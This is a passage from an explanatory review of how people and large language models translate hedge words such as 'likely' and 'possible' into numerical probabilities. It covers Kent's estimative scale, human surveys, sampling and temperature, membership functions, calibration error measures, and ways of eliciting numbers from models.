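# The Probabilities Language Models Attach to Hedge Words, and How to Measure Them

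## Hedge words, their meaning to people, and how a language model answers

A hedge word is a word or short phrase, such as "likely", "possible", "almost certain" or "a good chance", that indicates how probable or certain something is without giving a number. Doctors use hedge words to describe the risk of side effects, and intelligence analysts use them to describe the risk of war. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use them too. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) point out that when people ask these models whether a treatment will work or an investment is risky, the replies mostly express uncertainty in words instead of percentages. A patient who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% may decide differently from one who takes it to mean 30%, so it matters which number or range of numbers people and models each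 attach to a word.

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied what probabilities people attach to hedge words. Work on language models is much newer and takes many of its word lists and measures from that research, so the human findings come first.

### Sherman Kent's odds

In March 1951 the US intelligence community issued an estimate concluding that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the body at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that had approved the wording. His 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* recounts that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the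 other members of the Board the same question. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, although all of them had agreed to the sentence. Kent wondered how many of the office's 28 earlier estimates contained wording that people had agreed on without agreeing on the odds.

With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent tried to fix the meanings. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then gave this up because the evidence behind an estimate could never support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the odds and had five steps:

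- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent and Foster treated "likely" as a synonym of "probable", and "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not". They kept "possible" off the scale. They wanted analysts to use it only for events that were neither certain nor impossible and for which nobody could responsibly quote odds, and never to write "serious possibility" or "barely possible". Kent conceded that ordinary speakers also use "possible" for a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent. The essay is slightly inconsistent about "unlikely", which a note to readers explains as a chance of about one in four, while the chart centres the "probably not" group on 30%.

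Some colleagues pinned the chart to their office walls. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions give language false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning. Kent eventually gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

A later experiment gives the poets' second objection some support. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, which by then had an official scale on which "likely", for instance, means 55% to 80%. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer meant. Without any guidance, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to a table of definitions raised the overlap only to 39%. About half the participants never clicked it, and those who did still reached only 44%, opening the table for an average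 of two of the eight sentences. Printing the numbers in brackets beside the phrase helped much more, raising the overlap to 66%.

### What surveys of people found

Researchers usually find out what a hedge word means to people by asking them for a number. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, did this with 188 people and 41 phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, except that "quite likely" came out at .79 and "quite unlikely" at .11, rather than the .21 that would mirror .79. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, later found the same pattern more generally, with positive expressions lying closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for phrases built on the word "chance".

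Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, tabulated averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies used different instructions and formats, but for most expressions the averages varied only modestly. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance between a word and the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of certainty, "very likely" should mean about 85%.

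The second project, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), was a meta-analysis, meaning a statistical pooling of separate studies. It covered 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and 35 expressions. The averages rose in roughly even steps from 7.24% for "impossible" to 94.79% for "definite". The average for "impossible" seems oddly high, and Mosteller and Youtz had put it at 1%. This is probably partly because answers cannot fall below zero, so stray answers can only pull the average up. A more serious problem is that, for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed from one another by clearly more than chance would explain.

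Most of the pooled studies were small, with a median of 70 participants. A much larger collection, Adam Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), contains the answers of more than 5,000 people to an online quiz in which each person gave a percentage for 19 phrases. The table's first three columns of figures come from the *Tidy Tuesday* (2026) summary of that quiz, which covers 5,174 people. The last column comes from the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 internet survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. The standard deviation measures how far a typical answer lies from the mean. The "middle half" is the range left after removing the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

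| Phrase | Mean (%), quiz | Median (%), quiz | Standard deviation, quiz | Median (middle half), 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little chance | 11.7 | 10 | 8.1 | 10 (5–15) |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 20 | 11.3 | 20 (10–30) |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 40 | 17.7 | no figure |
| About even | 50.0 | 50 | 3.7 | 50 (50–50) |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 60 | 20.5 | no figure |
| Probable | 71.4 | 75 | 12.0 | 70 (60–75) |
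| Likely | 72.6 | 75 | 10.3 | 70 (65–75) |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 90 | 10.9 | 90 (80–95) |

The two surveys agree closely, with medians never more than five points apart. The old rule for "very" also works well for "highly". Applied to the quiz's 72.6 for "likely", it predicts 86.3 for "highly likely", and the observed mean is 85.3. The decimals deserve little weight. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the quiz answers were multiples of ten and almost another third ended in a five. A one-point difference, such as the one between "likely" and "probable", therefore has no practical meaning.

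The spread of answers varies far more from phrase to phrase. Nearly everyone agrees on "about even". "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases, although British intelligence officially defines it as 40% to 50%, and the average answer lies above that range. Neither survey included "possible" on its own, which Mosteller and Youtz singled out as the word with distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis and colleagues report that its average in the older human data is about 37%, but that the answers fall into two groups, one near zero and the other near 50%. The average may therefore match hardly anyone's understanding of the word.

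People differ in the words they use for probabilities as well as in the numbers they attach to those words. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which 20 people put eleven probabilities, shown as sectors on a wheel of chance, into their own words. They produced 111 different phrases. Even for one person, a phrase can cover a range of probabilities. In another experiment, people named the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could cover, and the typical width of that range varied from about 0.1 for "almost certain" to more than 0.5 for "possible". Researchers try to capture this vagueness with membership functions, which are curves that show how well a word fits each probability from 0 to 1.

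People agree more on the order of hedge words than on the probabilities they attach to them. In a 2005 experiment, Dhami and Wallsten ranked the phrases in each participant's personal vocabulary and found that phrases at the same rank had similar meanings for different people, even when the words had little in common. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian participants that found the same pattern. The three groups ranked 23 phrases fairly consistently but gave considerably different numbers for them. A person or a language model can therefore put hedge words in the right order and still attach unusual probabilities to them.

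Wallsten and Budescu report a survey of 442 students that helps explain why people keep using hedge words. About 65% preferred to give their own uncertain opinions in words, since words are easier and more natural, while 70% preferred to receive other people's opinions as numbers. Wallsten and Budescu also report that people who receive a forecast in words generally interpret it as closer to 50% than the forecaster intended.

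### How a language model produces its answer

Putting the survey question to a language model is easy. Interpreting the reply takes some knowledge of how the model arrives at it.

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. As *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out, the probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it. For example, if a model gives "almost" a probability of 0.2 as the next word, and gives "certain" a probability of 0.6 after "almost", the phrase "almost certain" has a probability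 of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

That 0.12 is the probability that the model writes the phrase. The probability the phrase stands for, which might be 95%, is a different quantity, and how often the model is right when it uses the phrase is a third.

A setting called temperature governs how the software picks among the tokens. Suppose someone asks a model what percentage "likely" stands for, and the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "70", 0.3 to "75" and 0.2 to "80". At a temperature of 1 the software draws at random in exactly those proportions. At any other temperature *T* it first adjusts each probability *p* according to the formula

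$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

which raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the favourite gains. At a temperature of 2 they become roughly 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As the temperature approaches zero the answer is always "70". The average moves too: it is 73.5 at a temperature of 1 and 70 near zero. A model that gives the same number every time may simply be running at a low temperature.

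One reply, then, is a single draw from a spread of possible replies. Researchers measure the spread by repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting the answers. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models about each of eleven hedge words ten times. They left the temperature at each provider's default because that is the setting most users get, but they acknowledge that defaults differ between providers and may account for some of the differences in spread. Ten draws also give only a rough estimate. If a model answers "70" half the time, the share observed in ten draws will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a hundred draws.

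If a provider discloses next-token probabilities, a researcher can read the spread of answers from a single request instead of sampling repeatedly. This works best when the model replies immediately with a number that is a single token. Some models split "75" into two tokens, so the researcher has to multiply their probabilities. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The probabilities at the final number then apply only to that reasoning, and different reasoning might have led to a different number, so the researcher has to sample the whole reply many times.

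A language model calculates next-token probabilities through a series of steps called layers, often several dozen of them. It first converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then revises every token's list using the lists for the tokens before it, so the list for "likely" after "rain is" comes to differ from the list for "likely" after "war is". The list for a piece of text at a given layer is called a hidden state, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last one. Anyone can inspect the hidden states of a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers fixed during training. Developers of closed models generally keep hidden states private. The numbers in a hidden state have no labels, so inspecting them does not directly show whether the model treats "likely" as meaning about 70%.

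Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that uses people's ratings, comparisons and choices to estimate how strongly they experience something, such as the loudness of a tone or the heaviness of a weight. Its methods suit hedge words, in both people and language models, because we can't directly observe the scale on which a subject places "likely" or "possible" and have to infer it from a pattern of answers.

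## What it means for a word to carry a distribution

The probability a model attaches to "likely" could refer to any of five quantities. All five can differ for the same word and model, and researchers have sometimes compared one quantity in people with a different one in models.

### Five quantities

The simplest thing to ask for is the single best number that a person or model would put in place of the word. Petridis and colleagues asked for it by telling their models to reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100. The spread of answers from repeated sampling is the model's reported distribution. Suppose the model answers 70 in 60 of 100 conversations, 75 in 30 and 80 in 10. The reported distribution then gives those numbers probabilities of .6, .3 and .1.

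A membership function describes how well a word fits each probability. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, used a value of 0 for probabilities the word does not cover, 1 for those it definitely covers, and values in between for those it covers to some degree. For "likely", the values might be .4 at 55%, 1 at 70% and .9 at 80%. These add up to 2.3 and don't have to add up to 1, because a word that fits 70% perfectly can fit 80% almost as well.

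The usage distribution is the spread of the model's confidence across its own statements that use the word. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to being right, and a researcher has to measure it without relying on the word itself. The hit rate is the share of those statements that turn out to be true, regardless of the model's confidence.

An invented model shows how far apart the five can lie for "likely":

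| Quantity | Invented result for "likely" |
|---|---|
| Single best number | 70% |
| Reported distribution | 70 (60% of answers), 75 (30%), 80 (10%) |
| Membership function | 1 from 65% to 80%, falling to 0 at 50% and 95% |
| Usage distribution | mostly between 75% and 95%, with a mean of 85% |
| Hit rate | 62% |

Nothing in the table is contradictory. This model gives "likely" the meaning most people give it, saves the word for answers it is rather sure of, and is overconfident about those answers. A simple equation links the usage distribution to the hit rate. If *w* is the word and *p* the model's confidence, then

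$$\text{hit rate}(w)=\sum_p P(\text{true}\mid p,w)\,P(p\mid w)$$

When a well-calibrated model has confidence *p* in a set of statements, a fraction *p* of them come true. If that also holds among the statements that use the word, the word's hit rate equals the mean of its usage distribution, but here the two differ by 23 percentage points.

Duan and colleagues compared people and models in a way that mixes these quantities. Their table for people lists 115 hedge words and phrases with an average number for each, based on a mean of 336 ratings per phrase, so it holds single best numbers. For each model they fitted a score to every phrase, choosing the scores that best predicted which of the model's answers were correct. Suppose an answer carries one phrase, the phrase has a score of *c*, and a fraction *h* of the answers with that phrase are correct. The fitting procedure then minimises

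$$-h\log c-(1-h)\log(1-c)$$

which is smallest when *c* equals *h*. The fitted score is therefore a hit rate, apart from an adjustment that pulls the scores of similar phrases together. Duan and colleagues present it as the amount of probability a phrase should convey, and treat the gap between the two tables as a difference in what the phrases mean to people and to models. But a model that understood "possible" exactly as people do would still get a high score for the word if the questions were easy.

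### Where the spread comes from

When asked what probability "likely" means, people or models might give answers from 60% to 85%. Some of the spread may come from vagueness, since one person can accept the word for a whole range of probabilities at once. Some may be noise between samples, as when a model answers 70% in one conversation and 75% in the next. If the answers come from several people or models, they may also differ because the word means different things to each.

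With enough repeated answers, a researcher can separate noise from differences between models, because the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{average variance within a model}+\text{variance of the models' means}$$

This holds if every model contributes the same number of answers. The two parts can move in opposite directions. When Petridis and colleagues asked their 19 models to explain each number, a typical model's answers varied less from one attempt to the next, but the models differed more from one another.

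Vagueness doesn't appear in that equation. A model running at a temperature near zero may answer 70 every time and still accept "likely" as a description of anything from 60% to 85%. The spread of repeated answers may partly reflect vagueness, since a model may switch between several numbers if they suit the word about equally well. But a researcher can only find out by measuring the membership function separately and comparing it with the spread.

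A histogram of answers from many people raises a similar problem. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a paper written in the late 1980s, show why. They treat the meaning of a vague word as a range with uncertain limits. If *m*(*A*) is the probability that the word means the range *A*, the membership value at a point *p* is the total probability of all the ranges that contain it:

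$$\mu(p)=\sum_{A\,\ni\,p} m(A)$$

Dubois and Prade let *m*(*A*) represent either one person's uncertainty about the meaning or the share of a group who take the word to mean *A*. Suppose five people out of ten take "likely" to mean 60% to 80%, three take it to mean 65% to 90%, and two take it to mean 70% to 95%, all with sharp limits. The curve is .5 at 62%, .8 at 67%, 1 at 75%, .5 at 85% and .2 at 92%. It rises and falls gradually even though nobody in the group finds the word vague. One person who wavered between the same three ranges in the same proportions would produce the same curve.

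Most surveys collect even less than this, since each person gives one number and not the limits of their range. For example, the two clusters of answers for "possible" don't mean that any one person associates the word with two separate clusters of probabilities.

People seem to know that others use these words differently. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) mentions earlier findings that people assign wider ranges to a phrase when someone else uses it than when they use it themselves. Asking people what they mean by "likely" is therefore different from asking what others mean by it. Language models learn from text by many writers, so a model asked what "likely" stands for may in effect be estimating what people in general mean by it. Its reported distribution would then include differences between people, even though only one model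 answered. In *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) raise a related doubt about surveys of people. They consider it unclear whether a task that asks for numbers measures what a word means, how people use it, or what people believe about either.

### From choosing a word to a usage distribution

Suppose a model has a fixed rule for choosing its words. At each level of confidence *p* it chooses the word *w* with probability *P*(*w* | *p*). The usage distribution runs the other way. It is *P*(*p* | *w*), the probability of each level of confidence given that the model chose the word. Bayes' theorem turns one into the other:

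$$P(p\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid p)\,P(p)}{\sum_q P(w\mid q)\,P(q)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every level of confidence *q*. The prior, *P*(*p*), is how often the model has confidence *p* across all the questions it faces.

The table describes an invented model with only four levels of confidence. It gives the model's rule for "likely" and the resulting usage distribution under two priors.

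| Confidence | Chance of choosing "likely" | Usage distribution with equal priors | Usage distribution with priors of .1, .1, .2 and .6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .6 | .3 | .188 | .097 |
| .7 | .6 | .375 | .194 |
| .8 | .5 | .312 | .323 |
| .9 | .2 | .125 | .387 |
| Mean confidence | | about .74 | .80 |

The top figure in the equal-priors column is .075 (.3 × .25) divided by .4, the sum of the four such products. In the last column, it is .03 (.3 × .1) divided by .31.

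The rule is the same in both columns, but the mean rises by six points because the model's confidence is higher on the second set of questions. The most common confidence behind "likely" moves from .7 to .9. The model uses the word for only a fifth of its answers at .9, but six in ten of its answers in the second set are at that level, so they form the largest single group behind the word. If the model is also well calibrated, the share of its "likely" answers that are correct rises from 74% to 80%.

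Two models could therefore choose their words by the same rule and have different usage distributions just because one researcher asked school science questions and another asked about obscure history. A fair comparison requires asking both models the same questions and checking that their confidence is spread in the same way. Otherwise, the researcher can recover the rule by multiplying each usage share by the word's overall frequency and dividing by the prior. For a confidence of .9 in the last column, .387 × .31 ÷ .6 gives the original .2.

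To guess how confident a model is when it writes "likely", a reader likewise needs some idea of which words the model uses at different levels of confidence and how often its confidence is high.

### Two readings of "possible"

Van Tiel and colleagues describe a logical reading of "possible", on which "it is possible that *x*" is true whenever the probability of *x* is above zero. An event with a 95% chance of happening is therefore possible, but people who hear that rain is "possible" tomorrow don't expect it with 95% confidence. Van Tiel and colleagues contrast the logical reading with older survey data, in which the median answer for "possible" was 38.5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 42.7 percentage points. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people interpret and use the word for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of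 42%.

One person may say that "possible" describes a 95% chance because it is true that such an event is possible, while another may say it doesn't because that would be an odd way to describe it. The first person's membership function for "possible" is flat from just above zero up to 100%, and the second person's has a hump somewhere below the middle. A researcher who asks a language model how well "possible" fits 95% therefore has to make clear whether the question is about what is true or what would be natural to say.

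It doesn't follow that the word has two meanings. People could give it the logical meaning and still save it for lower probabilities, because better words are available for high ones. A small invented example shows how. Let the probability be any whole percentage from 1 to 100, all equally common, and give the speaker three words. "Possible" is true of all 100 values, "likely" is true of the 50 values above 50%, and "almost certain" is true of the 10 values above 90%. A listener who takes each word literally, and considers every value allowed by the word equally probable, has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the right value after "possible". The chance is 1 in 50 after "likely" and 1 in 10 after "almost certain". Now let the speaker choose among the true words in proportion to those chances:

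- at 95%, the speaker says "possible" about 8% of the time
- at 70%, the speaker says "possible" a third of the time
- at 40%, the speaker always says "possible", since it is the only true word of the three

By Bayes' theorem, the average probability behind "possible" is then about 36%, although the word itself rules out only zero. Without the other two words, the average would be 50.5%. Adding "unlikely" for values below 50% raises the average from 36% to about 47%, because the speaker now uses "unlikely" for many of the low values. The usage distribution of a word depends on which other words the speaker can choose from.

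van Tiel and colleagues tested this type of explanation on real speakers. They showed 255 people pictures of vases holding 100 red and black marbles and asked them to complete a sentence about the chance of drawing a red one, without using numbers. They then fitted four models of a speaker to the 26 expressions they analysed. Two of the models gave each word a sharp threshold, and two gave it a best-fitting probability with a gradual decline on either side. Within each pair, one speaker cared only about saying something true, while the other also tried to help a listener guess the right probability. All four models allowed for some words coming to mind more easily than others.

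The researchers scored each model on how well it predicted the answers of 60 participants left out of the fitting. The best model combined the helpful speaker with gradual meanings. Sharp thresholds were 63.2 points behind it when combined with the speaker who cared only about truth (standard error 15.3), but only 6.4 points behind when combined with the helpful speaker (standard error 8.0), so the data could not separate that combination from the best model. A word's usage can therefore look gradual whether or not its meaning is. In language models too, a hump in the usage distribution for "possible" is compatible with a flat membership function.

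Hedge words also have a use that none of the five quantities captures well. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes experiments in which people learned that batteries in a test lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. When asked how long a battery "can" last, they chose 3.5 hours. They chose 2.5 hours as a "likely" duration, although the chance of exactly that duration may be far below 50%. Here "likely" marks a typical value within a range of outcomes, so a probability such as 70% does not describe its meaning.

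### "Maybe" and exactly even odds

"Maybe" and "exactly even odds" both centre on 50%, but "maybe" covers a much wider range of probabilities. Beta distributions can express this difference. They are a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 whose position and width depend on two positive numbers. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Beta(2, 2) could represent "maybe". Its density at a probability *s* is 6*s*(1 − *s*), with a mean of .5 and a standard deviation of about .22. Exactly even odds would be a spike at .5, or perhaps a narrow curve such as Beta(200, 200), which has a standard deviation of .025.

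The single best number is 50% for both phrases, so it does not distinguish them. Hit rates may not either, since both kinds of statement could be true half the time. Repeated questioning also fails if a model answers 50 to both every time. A membership function can distinguish them because it records whether 35% is still an acceptable "maybe". A usage distribution can too, if the model uses "maybe" over a wider range of confidence.

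The extra width matters if the listener will learn from experience, but not for a single bet at fixed odds. Only the mean counts for such a bet, so "maybe" and "exactly even" lead to the same decision. Dubois and Prade compare a coin about which you know nothing with one that has come up heads half the time in 1,000,000 tosses. You are equally unsure of the next toss in both cases, but you know far more about the second coin. Suppose the two beta distributions describe the unknown chance of heads for two coins, and each coin then lands heads once. The estimate for the "maybe" coin rises from .5 to .6, while the estimate for the other rises to about .501.

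### Certainty phrases as probability distributions

Studies of calibration have mostly given each hedge word one number. Ulmer and colleagues report that researchers either choose these numbers by rule of thumb or take them from surveys. Wang and colleagues propose giving each phrase a probability distribution instead. They argue that people use a phrase such as "high confidence" for a range, perhaps 80% to 100%, and that different people understand the same phrase differently. A distribution can also distinguish "maybe" from even odds, and it can still represent a single number (as a spike) or a range (as a flat block). *Developmental trajectories in the understanding of everyday uncertainty terms* (2022), a study of how children come to understand such words, also uses probability distributions to represent the words' vagueness.

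Some of Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from a survey of 142 radiologists. For "possibly", 4.9% chose the range from 0% to 5%, 17.6% chose 10% to 25%, 16.9% chose 25% to 75%, and 0.7% (one person) chose 75% to 90%. Wang and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to each phrase by matching the mean and variance of the answers. For instance, a phrase with a mean of .7 and a standard deviation of .1 becomes Beta(14, 6).

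They then changed the usual test of calibration. Normally, a researcher sorts statements into bins by their stated probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of true statements, and averages the gaps. Wang and colleagues spread each statement over all the bins. A "maybe" statement counts as about .15 of a statement in the bin from 40% to 50%, and as about .03 of one in the bin from 90% to 100%. As the bins become very narrow, the calculation turns into

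$$\hat r(s)=\frac{\sum_n f_n(s)\,y_n}{\sum_n f_n(s)},\qquad \text{error}=\int_0^1\left|\hat r(s)-s\right|\bar f(s)\,ds$$

Here *f*ₙ is the curve for the phrase in statement *n*, *y*ₙ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and *f̄* is the average of all the curves.

Wang and colleagues improve calibration by replacing some of the words. They reason that nudging Beta(2, 2) to Beta(2, 2.2) would be useless because no English phrase corresponds to the result. Their method calculates how replacing each phrase with each of the others would change the calibration error, then finds the best overall set of swaps while limiting the change in how often each phrase appears. For example, the result might be to change 30% of a model's "likely" statements to "maybe". They also tried the method on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, using the more detailed CT scan to check the X-ray report.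 For edema, a build-up of fluid, the resulting advice to radiologists was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may". Wang and colleagues warn against overdoing this, since reports that use "maybe" for everything would be of little use.

They also tested then-leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With curves fitted to a survey of people, GPT-4o had a calibration error of .20 on a set of science questions and .37 on a set built around common misconceptions. With a list of 12 phrases and curves that GPT-4o proposed, the errors fell to .11 and .26. Wang and colleagues conclude that models do better with their own phrases and their own understanding of them. But the new list changed both the phrases and the curves, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved with GPT-4o's list, from .19 to .09 on the science questions.

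The error measure has a peculiarity that makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Consider a speaker who says "maybe" every time and is right half the time. With Beta(2, 2) for "maybe", the measured share of true statements is .5 at every point on the scale, and the error comes to

$$\int_0^1 |0.5-s|\,6s(1-s)\,ds=0.1875$$

A speaker who says "exactly even odds" every time, with a spike at .5, gets an error of zero for the same record. Now suppose the first speaker's confidence really does vary as Beta(2, 2) describes, and that 20% of the statements made with 20% confidence come true, 80% of those made with 80% confidence, and so on. This speaker is perfectly calibrated but still gets an error of almost 19 points, because the formula uses only the word "maybe" and can't separate the 20% statements from the 80% ones. One set of curves may therefore give lower errors partly because its curves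 are narrower. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare their word-swapping method with older techniques by reducing each curve to its mean. On that measure, the swaps lowered GPT-4o's error on the misconception questions from .22 to .10 and left it about the same on the science questions, where it was already small.

A more basic objection is that a membership function is not a probability distribution. Dividing a membership function by its total makes it add up to 1, but this assumes that all probabilities are equally common. This division produces the equal-priors column in the worked example. It also loses information, because a word that fits 70% perfectly and a word that fits it only moderately end up with the same curve if their membership functions have the same shape. Converting a distribution to a membership function can also lose information. Meeden (2008), in *Fuzzy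 set representation of a prior distribution*, gives an example in which four different probability densities lead to the same membership function, though under stricter conditions the match can be unique.

Dubois and Prade made the objection in a dispute with the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, who held that the membership value of "young" at a given age is just the conditional probability *P*(young | age). They replied that if "young" stands for a definite range of ages, a known age is either inside or outside it, so the probability can only be 1 or 0. They accepted Cheeseman's reading for a group of people who each use a different sharp cutoff, because the value is then the share of people who would call someone of that age young. They also accepted that anyone who knows how common each age is can multiply the membership function by that prior to get a proper probability distribution.

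Wang and colleagues' curves should be judged in the same way. Those fitted to the radiologists' survey describe differences between people, but the calibration formula uses them as though they described one speaker's varying confidence. That could be a reasonable approximation, but only a measured usage distribution would show whether it is. The prior that the conversion requires is easier to find for a language model than for a radiologist, because a researcher can choose the questions and measure the model's confidence on each one.

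## Asking the model for a number

In direct scaling, a researcher measures a quantity by asking a subject to state its size, for example by rating the loudness of a tone from 0 to 100. For hedge words, the researcher asks the model for one or more probabilities and uses the reply as the measurement. This method requires little arithmetic and no access to the model's hidden states, but small changes in the question can change the answer.

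### Four ways to ask

The simplest request is for one number. Petridis and colleagues gave their models each word on its own, with a scale on which 0 meant the event will definitely not happen, 50 a coin flip and 100 that it definitely will. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) instead put the word in a sentence, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked models for the probability, between 0 and 1, that this would happen. Sentences are closer to how people normally encounter hedge words, but the answer may then depend partly on how plausible the event is.

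A single number doesn't show how wide a range the word covers. To find that out, a researcher can ask for the lowest probability the word could stand for, the best estimate and the highest. Wintle and colleagues did this with 809 people and seven phrases, and turned each person's three answers into a triangular membership function. If the answers are *a*, *b* and *c*, the function is

$$\mu(p)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p-a}{b-a} & \text{if } a\le p\le b\\[6pt]\dfrac{c-p}{c-b} & \text{if } b\le p\le c\\[6pt]0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

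If someone gives 55% as the lowest probability "likely" could mean, 70% as the best estimate and 90% as the highest, the formula gives a value of .33 at 60%, 1 at 70% and .5 at 80%. Averaging the triangles of many people gives a curve for the group. The straight sides are an assumption, since three answers can't show whether a word fits everything from 65% to 80% equally well. The formula also gives a value of 0 to the lowest and highest probabilities, although the person named them as possible meanings. Some people give the three numbers in an illogical order, and in their main experiment Wintle and colleagues had to change 184 lowest values, 116 best estimates and 137 highest values to correct this.

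No published study appears to have asked a language model for these three numbers. The nearest evidence comes from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, in which Jhang (2026) asked models for five estimates of the probability of an event, rather than of a hedge word, in one reply, each with a weight. One model gave a single estimate of 2% for the chance that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. In a separate conversation it gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The two formats agreed well here, but in a larger comparison, asking for weights as well as several estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Jhang also warns that estimates from one reply are not independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in view. A model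 that has just given 55 as the lowest value for "likely" may therefore choose a different best estimate from one that starts with the best estimate. Asking for each value in a fresh conversation avoids this, though the answers may then be out of order, as people's sometimes are.

A researcher can also measure the membership function point by point, as Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues originally did. For example, the researcher asks how well "likely" describes a 60% chance, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (perfectly). Covering 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points takes 21 questions per word, or 231 for eleven words before any repeats, but the curve can take any shape, including the flat one that a logical reading of "possible" would produce.

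This method also seems untried on hedge words in language models. Evidence from other rating tasks suggests that the exact values would depend on the scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested models that score texts, varying the number of points on the scale, whether it was continuous, and whether it included negative numbers. It reports that these changes moved scores by about a tenth of the scale and put about one text in five into a different category. A membership value of .6 might therefore have been .5 or .7 on another scale. Comparisons between words rated on the same scale should be less affected.

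A researcher can also read the whole reported distribution from next-token probabilities, if the provider discloses them. This means taking the probability of each number at the point where the answer begins, dropping any tokens that are not numbers and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Take the earlier example of a model that gives probabilities of .5 to 70, .3 to 75 and .2 to 80 for "likely". The mean is 73.5 and the standard deviation is

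$$\sqrt{0.5\,(70-73.5)^2+0.3\,(75-73.5)^2+0.2\,(80-73.5)^2}\approx3.9$$

The most probable answer is 70, but half of the probability lies above it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the most probable answer for models that judge the quality of texts. The mean agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. But if the provider lists only the most probable tokens, the researcher misses the tails and underestimates the standard deviation.

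Training for chat, like a low temperature, can narrow the spread of answers without making the word more precise. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested questions for which several numbers were equally valid answers. Models trained for chat put too much probability on one of them, exceeding the correct level by 29% to 50% depending on the model. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) offers the explanation that a question prompts the model to predict the best answer, and that concentrating probability on a single answer may then be the best strategy, whatever the model has learned about the alternatives. It recommends having models write out probabilities instead of reading them from token probabilities. For "likely", a researcher could ask the model what share of people would answer 60%, 70% and so on, although Jhang's results suggest that such lists can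 introduce other errors.

### Round numbers, reversed scales and reasoning

Language models strongly prefer round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five 94.2% of the time, although only 21 of the 101 available numbers are multiples of five. In a test on the knowledge questions, raising the temperature to 1 reduced this share only to 88.1%. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five 76.8% of the time.

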